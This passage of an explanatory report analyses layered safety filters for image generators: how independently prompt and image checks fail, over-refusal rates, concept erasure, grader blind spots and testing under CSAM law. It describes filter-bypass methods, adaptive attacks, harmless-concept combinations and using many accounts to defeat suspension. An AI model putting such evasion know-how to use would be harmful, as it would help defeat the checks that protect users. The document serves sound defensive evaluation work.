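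Both layers missed 27 pictures, about a third more than expected if their misses were independent. The prompt layer caught 78% of the pictures that the image layer caught, but only 69% of those that the image layer missed. Chance could explain much of that difference. If the prompt layer had caught nothing that the image layer missed, 87 pictures would have got through, so the result is much closer to independence than to complete overlap.

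The prompt layer is therefore worth having, even though it is the weaker of the two. Without it, 2.8% of the prompts would have led to a harmful picture reaching the user, compared with 0.9% with both layers.

OpenAI repeated the test in thinking mode, in which the system reasons about the request and can search the web before it draws. Thinking mode produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more, bringing the total to 6,944 pictures. Of these, 464 broke the rules. Both layers caught 173 of them, only the image layer caught 184, only the prompt layer caught 49, and neither caught 58. The image layer therefore missed 107 and the prompt layer missed 242. If these misses were independent, both layers would be expected to miss 464 · (107/464) · (242/464), or about 56, so the product rule was almost exactly right.

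### Lower recall, but no more harm

The two layers together caught 96.1% of the harmful pictures in instant mode but only 87.5% in thinking mode. The share they missed had tripled, yet the end-to-end unsafe rate barely changed. That rate is the share of prompts that produce a harmful picture, multiplied by the share of those pictures that the layers miss:

instant mode: 22.0% · 3.94% = 0.87%

thinking mode: 6.68% · 12.5% = 0.84%

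OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to respond to a hostile request with a safe picture instead of the one the user asked for. The model therefore produced far fewer violations for the layers to catch.

For every 1,000 prompts, instant mode produced about 220 harmful pictures, of which the layers caught 211 and missed 9. Thinking mode produced about 67, of which the layers caught 58 and missed 8. Nearly all of the roughly 150 harmful pictures that thinking mode avoided were ones the layers would have caught.

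If it had avoided both kinds at the same rate, the unsafe rate would have fallen to 0.26%. The actual rate was three times as high, a much larger departure from independence than in either comparison of the two filters.

This is probably because the requests that a generator can most easily recognise and change are also the easiest for a filter to block, so the remaining ones are harder for both. The prompt layer's recall fell from 77% to 48%, while the image layer's fell only from 87% to 77%, which suggests that the remaining prompts looked fairly innocent. But the two modes differ in more than their safety training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that training from that of, say, web search.

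The training still provides a useful backup. If an attacker got every request past both layers, about 22% of these prompts would produce a harmful picture in instant mode, compared with 7% in thinking mode.

### What another layer costs

Extra layers also cause extra false alarms. If two checks wrongly block shares f₁ and f₂ of harmless requests and do so independently, together they block

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

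Two checks that each wrongly block 1% of harmless images would together block 1.99% of them if their errors were independent. Overlap in these errors helps, because the checks then block fewer harmless images in total.

OpenAI's March 2025 system card for GPT-4o image generation compares the prompt and image checks alone with the same checks plus refusals by the chat model that receives the request. On prompts from outside testers, adding the refusals raised the safety score from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered the score for not over-refusing from 0.941 to 0.856. The table gives these results as failure rates and includes the card's two other tests.

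| Prompts | Unsafe result, without and with refusals | Over-refusal, without and with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| From outside testers | 4.5%, 2.9% | 5.9%, 14.4% |
| Written by AI | 3.1%, 2.5% | 10.1%, 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 7.1%, 6.8% | 0.4%, 0.7% |

On the outside testers' prompts, refusals removed about 36% of the unsafe results that the other checks had let through, but also stopped about 9% of the acceptable requests that would otherwise have succeeded. The chat model could partly tell unsafe requests from acceptable ones, but a 14.4% over-refusal rate would annoy a lot of users. On the prompts based on real-world use, refusals had very little effect on either unsafe results or acceptable requests.

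The trade-off also depended on the content. For violent, abusive or hateful images, refusals cut unsafe results from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised over-refusal from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic images, unsafe results fell only from 2.9% to 2.1%, and over-refusal rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. OpenAI generally allows violence in fiction and art, so many acceptable requests for violent images probably look like forbidden ones.

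OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't include this comparison, so the 2025 figures may not describe its current products.

### Harmless things that are harmful together

Most layers handle harmful combinations badly when each concept is harmless on its own. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* uses prompts covering 51 such pairs, such as a syringe and white powder. A classifier trained for the purpose checked whether each picture showed both concepts and whether the combination was unsafe. The table shows results for four of the ten models tested.

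| Model | Drew both concepts | Drew an unsafe combination | Safe when both concepts appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 41.5% | 14.7% |
| SDXL | 76.8% | 71.6% | 6.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4% | 90.6% | 3.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 98.4% | 0.9% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks safest mainly because it often failed to draw both things in the prompt. Better models follow instructions more closely, so they draw more of the harmful combinations.

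FLUX.1's result partly reflects how the team chose the prompts. They screened the prompts with FLUX.1 and kept only those for which it drew the right concepts. Annotators then confirmed that the same pictures were unsafe, so a prompt that FLUX.1 handled safely had little chance of staying in the set. The trend among the other models is therefore better evidence.

The team then ran eight filters on unsafe pictures from FLUX.1, mixed with some safe ones. Stable Diffusion's own checker caught none of the unsafe pictures, and another detector of explicit images caught 0.6%. Q16, a more general image filter, caught 52.9%. NSFW-T, which reads only the prompt, caught 83.1%, the most of any single filter.

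NSFW-T and Q16 together missed 7.90%. If their failures were independent, the combined miss rate would be the product of their separate miss rates, 16.93% × 47.07%, or 7.97%. As in OpenAI's test, a prompt check and an image check failed almost independently.

The published accuracy and precision imply that NSFW-T wrongly flagged about 35% of the safe examples, and combining it with Q16 did no better. Q16 alone wrongly flagged about 1%. A service could hardly use a combination that blocks a third of harmless requests, however well the two filters complement each other.

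Training filters on such combinations raised their recall. One image filter, MultiHeaded, went from 21% to 91% on new prompts for pairs it had seen in training, and to 68% on new pairs. Its F1 score of 57.7% on the new pairs implies that only about half of its flags were correct. A second filter, PerspectiveVision, went from 25% to 85% on familiar pairs and 70% on new ones. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* describes this approach as brittle, though 70% is a large improvement on 25%. The harder problem is that new combinations can become offensive at any time, for example through a meme.

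Erasure did worse. The team tested nine methods on SDXL, using the ten pairs with the most prompts. Two of the methods only changed the instructions given to the model. The best method, KSCU, reduced unsafe combinations from 77% to 55%, but mostly by making the model worse at drawing two things at once. The share of pictures that contained both target concepts fell from 81% to 61%, and for unrelated pairs it fell from 89% to 71%. When both target concepts appeared, the picture was still unsafe 87% of the time. ESD and UCE damaged unrelated pairs slightly more than the pairs they were supposed to suppress.

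This is what one would expect from a method that removes single concepts. A developer can't remove syringes without also losing vaccination posters.

### Why different layers fail together

Some layers miss the same kinds of image because their developers concentrated on the same harm. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) compares Stable Diffusion 1.4 under several defences, including its image checker and ESD, with version 2.1, whose developers filtered the training data. The table shows how often each setup produced an unsafe picture. SafePatch is the paper's own method.

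| Defence | Sexual | Violence | Hate | Shocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 32% | 23% | 37% |
| Image checker | 8% | 28% | 18% | 31% |
| Filtered training data | 15% | 27% | 25% | 35% |
| ESD | 10% | 26% | 18% | 27% |
| SafePatch | 5% | 8% | 12% | 8% |

The image checker, filtered data and ESD work at different points, but all three reduced sexual content much more than violence. Even if their effects were independent, together they would cut sexual content from 23% to about 2%, but violence only from 32% to 19%, because each layer misses the large majority of violent images. SafePatch's result suggests that violence can be prevented and that the other three were aimed at other content.

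Layers can also miss the same images because they share embeddings. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the generator, prompt detectors such as AEIOU and the image checker all rely on CLIP. If CLIP represents a harmful picture as harmless, several layers can fail at once. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* found some evidence of this. In CLIP's vector space, pictures of harmful combinations tended to lie near or between pictures of the separate, harmless concepts. They were also close to the text for those concepts, but not necessarily to descriptions of the harm. Similarly, FLUX.1's attention maps showed where each object was, but no clear sign of the harmful relationship between the objects.

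Erasure can share a weakness with prompt filters. Many erasure methods change how the model responds to particular words, so an unusual wording may get past both the filter and the edit. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) contrasts these methods with MACE, which learns from unsafe images and suppresses the content in the latent image. MACE depended less on the prompt's wording, so it might complement a prompt filter better than UCE would, but its image quality was poor.

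Two layers can use the same model. OpenAI's Moderation API accepts both text and images, so a developer can use it to check the request and then the finished picture. The picture contains information that the request didn't, but both checks depend on one company's training data and categories, so a gap in the data or the categories can affect both checks.

Training checks on different data can make them less likely to miss the same images. Tech Policy Press describes two ways to detect child sexual abuse material. Some classifiers learn from confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The second kind can miss a picture in which the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit, but the first kind may recognise it. Adding another nudity detector to the second kind would probably help much less.

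It is hard to prove that a shared design causes shared failures. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied defences for language models using φ, a correlation that is 0 if two checks fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The highest value, 0.646, was for two probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. This was only 0.026 above the value expected without any shared mechanism, even though the probes read the same network, at different depths, and were trained on the same examples.

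That correlation comes from attacking each safeguard separately, which shows whether both are vulnerable to the same kinds of request. In a real stack, a single prompt has to get past every layer, so *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* also ran the prompts developed by attacking one safeguard against all the others. For OpenAI's two layers, which both faced the same requests, φ works out at about 0.08 in instant mode and 0.02 in thinking mode.

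*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* tested seven language-model defences and found that the labelling rules also affected which pair seemed to have a special connection. The researchers concluded that their data couldn't identify the cause.

### When the grader has the same blind spot

Mistakes by the grader can hide failures that the layers share. OpenAI's 685 pictures include only those its AI grader labelled as violations. If the grader and both layers miss the same kind of harm, pictures showing it count as safe and never appear in the two-by-two table.

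If the instant-mode test included 20 such pictures, the true number of misses would be 47 instead of 27, compared with about 27 expected if the layers missed images independently. The end-to-end unsafe rate would rise from 0.87% to 1.5%, and the overlap between the layers would look serious. The published counts don't rule this out, and OpenAI acknowledges in its card for Images 2.5 that automated policy labels may contain errors.

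Layers can also miss the same images because they enforce the same policy. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* tested 510 of its combined requests on OpenAI's GPT-image-2, and 84% led to a picture that was unsafe by the paper's definition. OpenAI's own test put the unsafe rate of Images 2.0 below 1%. The two tests used different prompts and different rules. For example, the paper treats a child in an arcade as underage gambling, but many companies would reasonably allow that picture. If OpenAI's policy allows it, the prompt check, the image check and the grader should all let it through.

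### Erasure and filters together

There is much less evidence about combining erasure with filters. *Beyond the Safety Tax* and *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* test both kinds of defence, but only separately.

Testing defences separately doesn't show how well they work together. In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, the image checker reduced sexual pictures from 23% to 8%, and ESD reduced them to 10%. If their effects were independent, using both would leave about 3.5%. But the checker might catch all of the sexual pictures that the ESD-edited model still makes, or none of them, so the combined rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

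OpenAI's thinking mode suggests that the real figure could be well above 3.5%. Like concept erasure, it makes the generator less likely to draw what a hostile prompt asks for, and it mostly prevented pictures that the filters would have caught. If erasure works best on explicit prompts and obvious nudity, it may do the same. An erasure method that acts on the picture instead of the words might overlap less with a prompt filter but more with an image check.

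## How can the whole stack be tested?

A developer can test a whole stack by running the same prompts with different layers switched on and recording which images would reach the user. The main result is the end-to-end unsafe rate, but this can also be low because the service refuses almost everything or because the grader misses failures. The rate also describes a single attempt, whereas an attacker can keep trying and learn from each refusal. Most testers can't legally run this test for images of child abuse.

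### What to record

Testers should measure over-refusal on harmless prompts at the same settings as the unsafe rate, because a filter can change both. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports a small experiment that ran 720 harmful and 250 harmless prompts through a small language model. Adding an input filter raised the number of harmless prompts that got no answer from 3 to 27. A tiered version, which also reviewed the model's answers to 79 of the 970 prompts, cut that number to 10, but the model still answered 40 of the harmful prompts. The tiered version's small advantage over one well-tuned filter did not hold consistently on prompts left out of the tuning, so testers should choose thresholds on one set of prompts and report results on another.

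A joint test should also record, for each layer, the harmful images that only that layer stops. Image quality needs testing mainly for dataset curation and fine-tuning, because a filter that only blocks images does not alter the ones it lets through.

Results by category can reveal gaps that an average hides. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) compares culture-specific prompts with a control group on five open-weight generators and gives the results for each filter separately. On average, 96% of the culture-specific prompts got past both the prompt filter and the image filter, compared with 88% of the controls. These bypass rates don't show how many of the pictures were harmful.

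### Sixteen versions of one product

Each of the four layers can be on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of a product, from the bare generator to the full stack. Testing all 16 shows what each layer does alone and what it adds to any combination of the others.

A tester can cover all 16 combinations of the four layers with four generators, because only dataset curation and fine-tuning change the generator. The tester needs one generator trained on filtered data and one trained on unfiltered data, each with and without fine-tuning. The prompt check and the image check can both score every request without blocking anything, and the tester can work out afterwards which images would have got through with either check, both or neither. Running OpenAI's 3,112 prompts once through each generator would produce 12,448 images. A layer that rewrites prompts, as VALOR does, needs extra runs because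 it changes the images the generator makes.

Training the model on unfiltered data is the expensive part, because the developer has to train a second full-size model that would be useless as a product. Two training runs can also differ by chance, so a single pair of models gives only a rough estimate of filtering's effect. Even the "unfiltered" dataset needs some filtering, since a developer can't lawfully keep known child abuse images in it.

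A cheaper plan is to test the other three layers in all eight combinations on the real product, and to measure curation on small models, as Friedrich and colleagues did. This plan would not measure how much curation adds to the full-size stack.

A layer's apparent value depends on which other layers are already on. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 in instant mode, the prompt check alone would have cut the unsafe rate from 22.0% to 5.0%. With the image check already on, adding the prompt check cut the rate from 2.8% to 0.9%. A developer deciding whether to keep the prompt check alongside the image check needs the second comparison.

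### Two benchmarks and the errors in I2P

Many of the results on prompt checks and concept erasure come from I2P, whose labels are unreliable. Jin, Weng and colleagues had people relabel all 4,703 of its prompts for *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark presented at the ICCV conference in 2025. The annotators judged 36.3% of the prompts safe or irrelevant and put another 35.1% under copyright, a category that the original labels lacked. They labelled only 2.6% as sexual, compared with 17.7% in the original labels.

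These errors matter most in tests of prompt checks, which get marked down for correctly passing a harmless prompt.

Jin and colleagues built their own benchmark by relabelling 8,797 supposedly harmful prompts from several sources, including I2P, and keeping 3,750. They added 10,000 harmless prompts from real users and 2,000 prompts from an attack program. To test image checks, they used about 11,400 human-labelled generated images. The table shows some results.

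| Check | What it reads | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Prompt | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Prompt | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| Google Text Moderation | Prompt | 75.9% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompt | 84.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Image | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| MultiHeaded | Image | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | Image | 86.4% | 2.9% |

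GPT-4o caught the most harmful prompts but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones, so it would be unusable as a prompt check in this form. Showing GPT-4o-mini a few examples halved its false alarm rate to 6.7% but lowered its recall to 76.6%. The 4.0% for OpenAI's image check is far below what Giakoumoglou and colleagues found for sexual and violent pictures. Jin and colleagues included categories that the tool doesn't cover for images, though that may not explain the whole difference.

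One test of a complete stack used GPT-4o-mini to check prompts and MultiHeaded to check images. Five attack programs tried to get 400 forbidden requests through it on several generators. An attack counted as successful only if it passed both checks and produced a harmful picture that matched the original request. Up to 58.5% of the attacks passed both checks, but no program succeeded more than 8.25% of the time on any generator, so a bypass rate can greatly overstate the harm.

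Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took more care to choose prompts that produce the intended content for *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark accepted for the AAAI conference in 2026. They collected 12,251 prompts, used GPT-4o to rewrite them more clearly, and removed near-duplicates. GPT-4o then sorted the prompts into 14 categories based on the policies of seven companies and services, and people checked the labels. The team generated images with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, dropped the prompts that failed, which left 6,432, and recorded what made each remaining image risky. By the team's measure, 74% of the images made from the final prompts were risky, compared with 32% for I2P.

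Their main metric, the risk ratio, counts a prompt as a failure if at least one of two pictures is risky, so it is higher than a rate per picture. The table shows the risk ratio for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four filters, applied separately and together.

| Filter | Explicit sexual content | Bloody content | Cartoon characters | Political figures | All 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 67.6% | 82.6% | 91.4% | 79.0% |
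| Keyword list | 2.1% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 17.8% | 11.9% |
| NSFW-T (prompt) | 1.3% | 26.1% | 58.8% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| NSFW-I (image) | 17.2% | 67.0% | 82.3% | 91.2% | 66.2% |
| Q16 (image) | 83.4% | 18.0% | 79.0% | 75.7% | 51.0% |
| All four | 0.0% | 11.2% | 3.0% | 17.7% | 8.9% |

The two image filters complement each other, since NSFW-I detects sexual content and Q16 detects blood. But the keyword list accounted for most of the reduction in the risk ratio, and the other three filters together lowered it only from 11.9% to 8.9%. The team had written that list for the benchmark's own categories, and the rewritten prompts describe their content plainly. The off-the-shelf word list in *JailbreakDiffBench* caught only 15.6% of harmful prompts. T2I-RiskyPrompt also contains no harmless prompts, so it can't be used to measure how many harmless prompts the four filters would block.

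Zhang and colleagues also compared nine defences that act inside the generator, again on Stable Diffusion 1.4. No method was best for everything. TRCE cut the risk ratio for copyrighted content from 82.6% to 15.7% and barely affected how well ordinary pictures matched their captions. MACE cut it to 28.1% and did much more damage to ordinary pictures. SPEED, which edits the weights directly, cut the ratio for political content from 91.4% to 20.1% but didn't help with copyrighted content. RECE made the model unusable in both tests.

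### How precise is 27 out of 3,112?

OpenAI's end-to-end rate for instant mode was 27 unsafe images in 3,112 attempts, or 0.87%. A new sample of similar prompts would give a slightly different figure. For a rate p measured on n attempts, the Wilson formula gives the interval

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) is about 0.6% to 1.3%. The upper end is about twice the lower end, so a test of this size can easily miss a real improvement. A developer would need about 5,400 prompts for each version of the product to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.87% to half that.

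If n test prompts produce no failures, the upper limit on the unsafe rate is roughly 3/n. A developer would therefore need about 3,000 prompts without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 in total to support that claim for each of ten categories.

The 6,944 attempts in thinking mode provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would, because OpenAI ran the same 3,112 prompts more than once. Treating every attempt as independent gives an interval of 0.65% to 1.08%. If repeated runs of a prompt always gave the same result, the interval would be closer to 0.57% to 1.22%. Neither interval accounts for grader mistakes or for differences between these prompts and what real attackers write.

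### Repeated attempts and suspended accounts

At 0.87% per attempt, the chance of at least one unsafe image in 100 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0087)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 58%

Using the two ends of the interval instead gives 45% and 72%.

Real attempts aren't independent. Perhaps 27 of OpenAI's prompts get past the defences every time and the other 3,085 never do. An attacker who repeated one prompt 100 times would then almost certainly fail, but one who tried 100 different prompts would still succeed more than half the time. Testers can find out how much success depends on the prompt by running each one many times and reporting the results per prompt.

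Account suspension limits how often someone can try. In instant mode, the two checks caught 658 of the 685 harmful images and missed 27. Suppose a service closes an account after k correct blocks, and each harmful image has the same chance of getting through. The chance that the user sees at least one harmful image before losing the account is

1 − (658/685)ᵏ

An attacker's chance of success is 11% if the service closes the account after three blocks and 33% if it does so after ten. But an attacker who can open ten accounts, each closed after three blocks, has a 70% chance. Closing accounts therefore helps only if new ones are hard to get.

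False alarms also limit how strict the service can be. If it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, an ordinary user would reach three blocks after about 300 of them. The service could avoid suspending these users by counting only blocks for serious violations, or by acting only when several blocks occur in a short time. A test of the whole product should include these account rules and record how many blocks came before each successful attack.

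### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of prompts is good for comparing two versions of a product. It becomes less useful once developers have patched the product against those prompts or trained a filter on them.

It can also give the wrong ranking. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the keyword list was the best single filter on the original prompts, but one attack program got past it in many categories. NSFW-T resisted that program but did worse against attacks written by language models. AEIOU, the prompt detector, resisted trial-and-error attacks but not an attacker who knew how it worked.

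In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) report that their adaptive attacker reached human-verified success rates of up to 13% on commercial models from OpenAI and Google, while the rates for older methods fell to near zero under the same grading.

The tester should report how many requests the attacker was allowed in an adaptive test, because a success rate after 50 requests is very different from one after 5,000. The tester should also report what the attacker knew about the defences and what the service revealed each time it blocked a request. Adaptive tests are harder to repeat than non-adaptive ones, so a developer needs both.

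Choosing prompts by their results can distort either kind. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) points out that if a test contains only prompts that a filter accepted, the harm rate is a property of that filter. For another of the paper's test sets, the researchers wrote the requests by hand, fixed the list before generating any video and dropped none afterwards. Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, which probably makes those two models look worse than the others in their comparison.

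### Who checks the grader?

People can't label every picture in a large test, so software does most of the grading. Its scores can closely match human ratings. *FVH-Bench* (2026) compares automated scores with the average ratings of three people on 300 generated images, and reports correlations of 0.89 to 0.94. The automated and human scores differed by an average of 0.20 to 0.35 points on a five-point scale.

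Agreement was much worse on pictures from well-defended commercial systems. Kharlapenko and colleagues labelled about 1,300 images from several generators themselves, counting only explicit violations as harmful. On four commercial models, NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, caught 5% to 24% of the violations. InternVL2, a vision-language model, caught 79% to 95%, but at most 35% of its flags were correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when given detailed written criteria, catching 70% to 91%, though 51% to 68% of its flags were correct. In one rerun of an older attack, the attack's own grader rated every attempt a success, while Gemini rated none a success.

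The human labels weren't perfect either. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and only 0.24 to 0.38 for violence, hate, self-injury and suicide.

Small grading errors matter a lot when failures are rare. If the true unsafe rate is π and the grader has recall r and false-positive rate f, the measured rate will be

rπ + f(1 − π)

If the true rate is 0.9%, a test with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would give a measured rate of 1.8%, twice the true one. Zhang and colleagues report 91.8% accuracy for their grader, which looks for the specific risky details that people listed for each prompt. That is accurate enough to compare risk ratios of 79% and 9%, but an error rate of about 8% would be too high to distinguish 0.9% from 0.5%.

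Researchers may validate a grader on a different task from the one they use it for. Kil and colleagues tested theirs partly by having it pick the safer image in each of 672 pairs. A grader can do this well and still set the threshold between safe and unsafe in the wrong place.

The grader should also be as different as possible from the checks under test. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) studied how well pictures follow prompts, not safety, but it found a relevant bias. When a vision-language model picked the best of 16 pictures, other vision-language models passed far more of its wrong picks than of the wrong pictures from a differently trained generator. Even a model from another family was too lenient. An AI grader may likewise misjudge the pictures that get past an AI image check. Having the same grader judge each picture ten times, as OpenAI did, reduces random errors but not this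 bias.

People therefore need to check some of the pictures the grader called safe, as well as those it flagged. In Jin and colleagues' results, the human-verified success rate is never higher than the automated one, which suggests that people reviewed only the grader's positives. Checking for misses takes a large sample. If people looked at 300 pictures graded safe and found no violations, as many as 1% of the pictures graded safe could still be violations, which is more than the total unsafe rate OpenAI reported.

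### Testing when the images are illegal

A tester who gets an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material could be committing a crime. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) compared the law of England and Wales with that of the United States. They found no US exemption, federal or state, that lets approved organisations test whether a system can produce such material. US federal law bans distributing intimate images of adults made without their consent, but not creating them, though some states go further.

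Britain has begun to create an exemption. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026, lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution. These testers could investigate whether someone built a tool to create illegal material, or test whether an ordinary tool can create it. The defence can cover images of child abuse, intimate images of adults and extreme pornography. The minister can set conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission.

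The UK government argued that without such testing, developers can't tell when safeguards fail or whether a fix works. According to its *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the regulations could also let organisations possess generators built to make abuse images, so that they can study these tools. But section 111 only gives ministers the power to set up the scheme, and in November 2026 Mai and colleagues reported that it was not yet operating.

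Some parts of a stack can be tested without making an image. Testing a prompt check takes only text, and *Position* urges providers to join programmes that share hostile prompts through trusted organisations. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a way to assess, without generating anything, whether someone has fine-tuned a model on abuse material, and in that work sensitive data stayed with organisations authorised to hold it. Mai and colleagues describe one such technique, which feeds random noise through a model and its add-on file and classifies the resulting internal activity. This could help a hosting site screen uploads, but it doesn't measure how often a complete product fails.

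For the rest, researchers use harmless stand-ins, such as the child wearing glasses in Creţu and colleagues' experiment, adult nudity in place of child abuse, or consenting adults in place of victims. Tests with stand-ins can show that a model is able to combine two things it learned separately, but not how often it would produce the illegal version. Mai and colleagues warn that a model may represent the real material differently, and that offenders may adapt models in ways these tests don't reproduce.

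Stand-ins are especially hard to use when testing a whole stack. A check trained to recognise child abuse should not flag an image of a child wearing glasses, so the experiment tests the training data and the weights but not the checks. A developer could train substitute checks to block children wearing glasses and test all four layers on that, but the substitutes might work better or worse than the real checks. Mai and colleagues suggest that authorised organisations repeat stand-in experiments on real material once the British scheme is running, which would show whether each stand-in gives accurate results.
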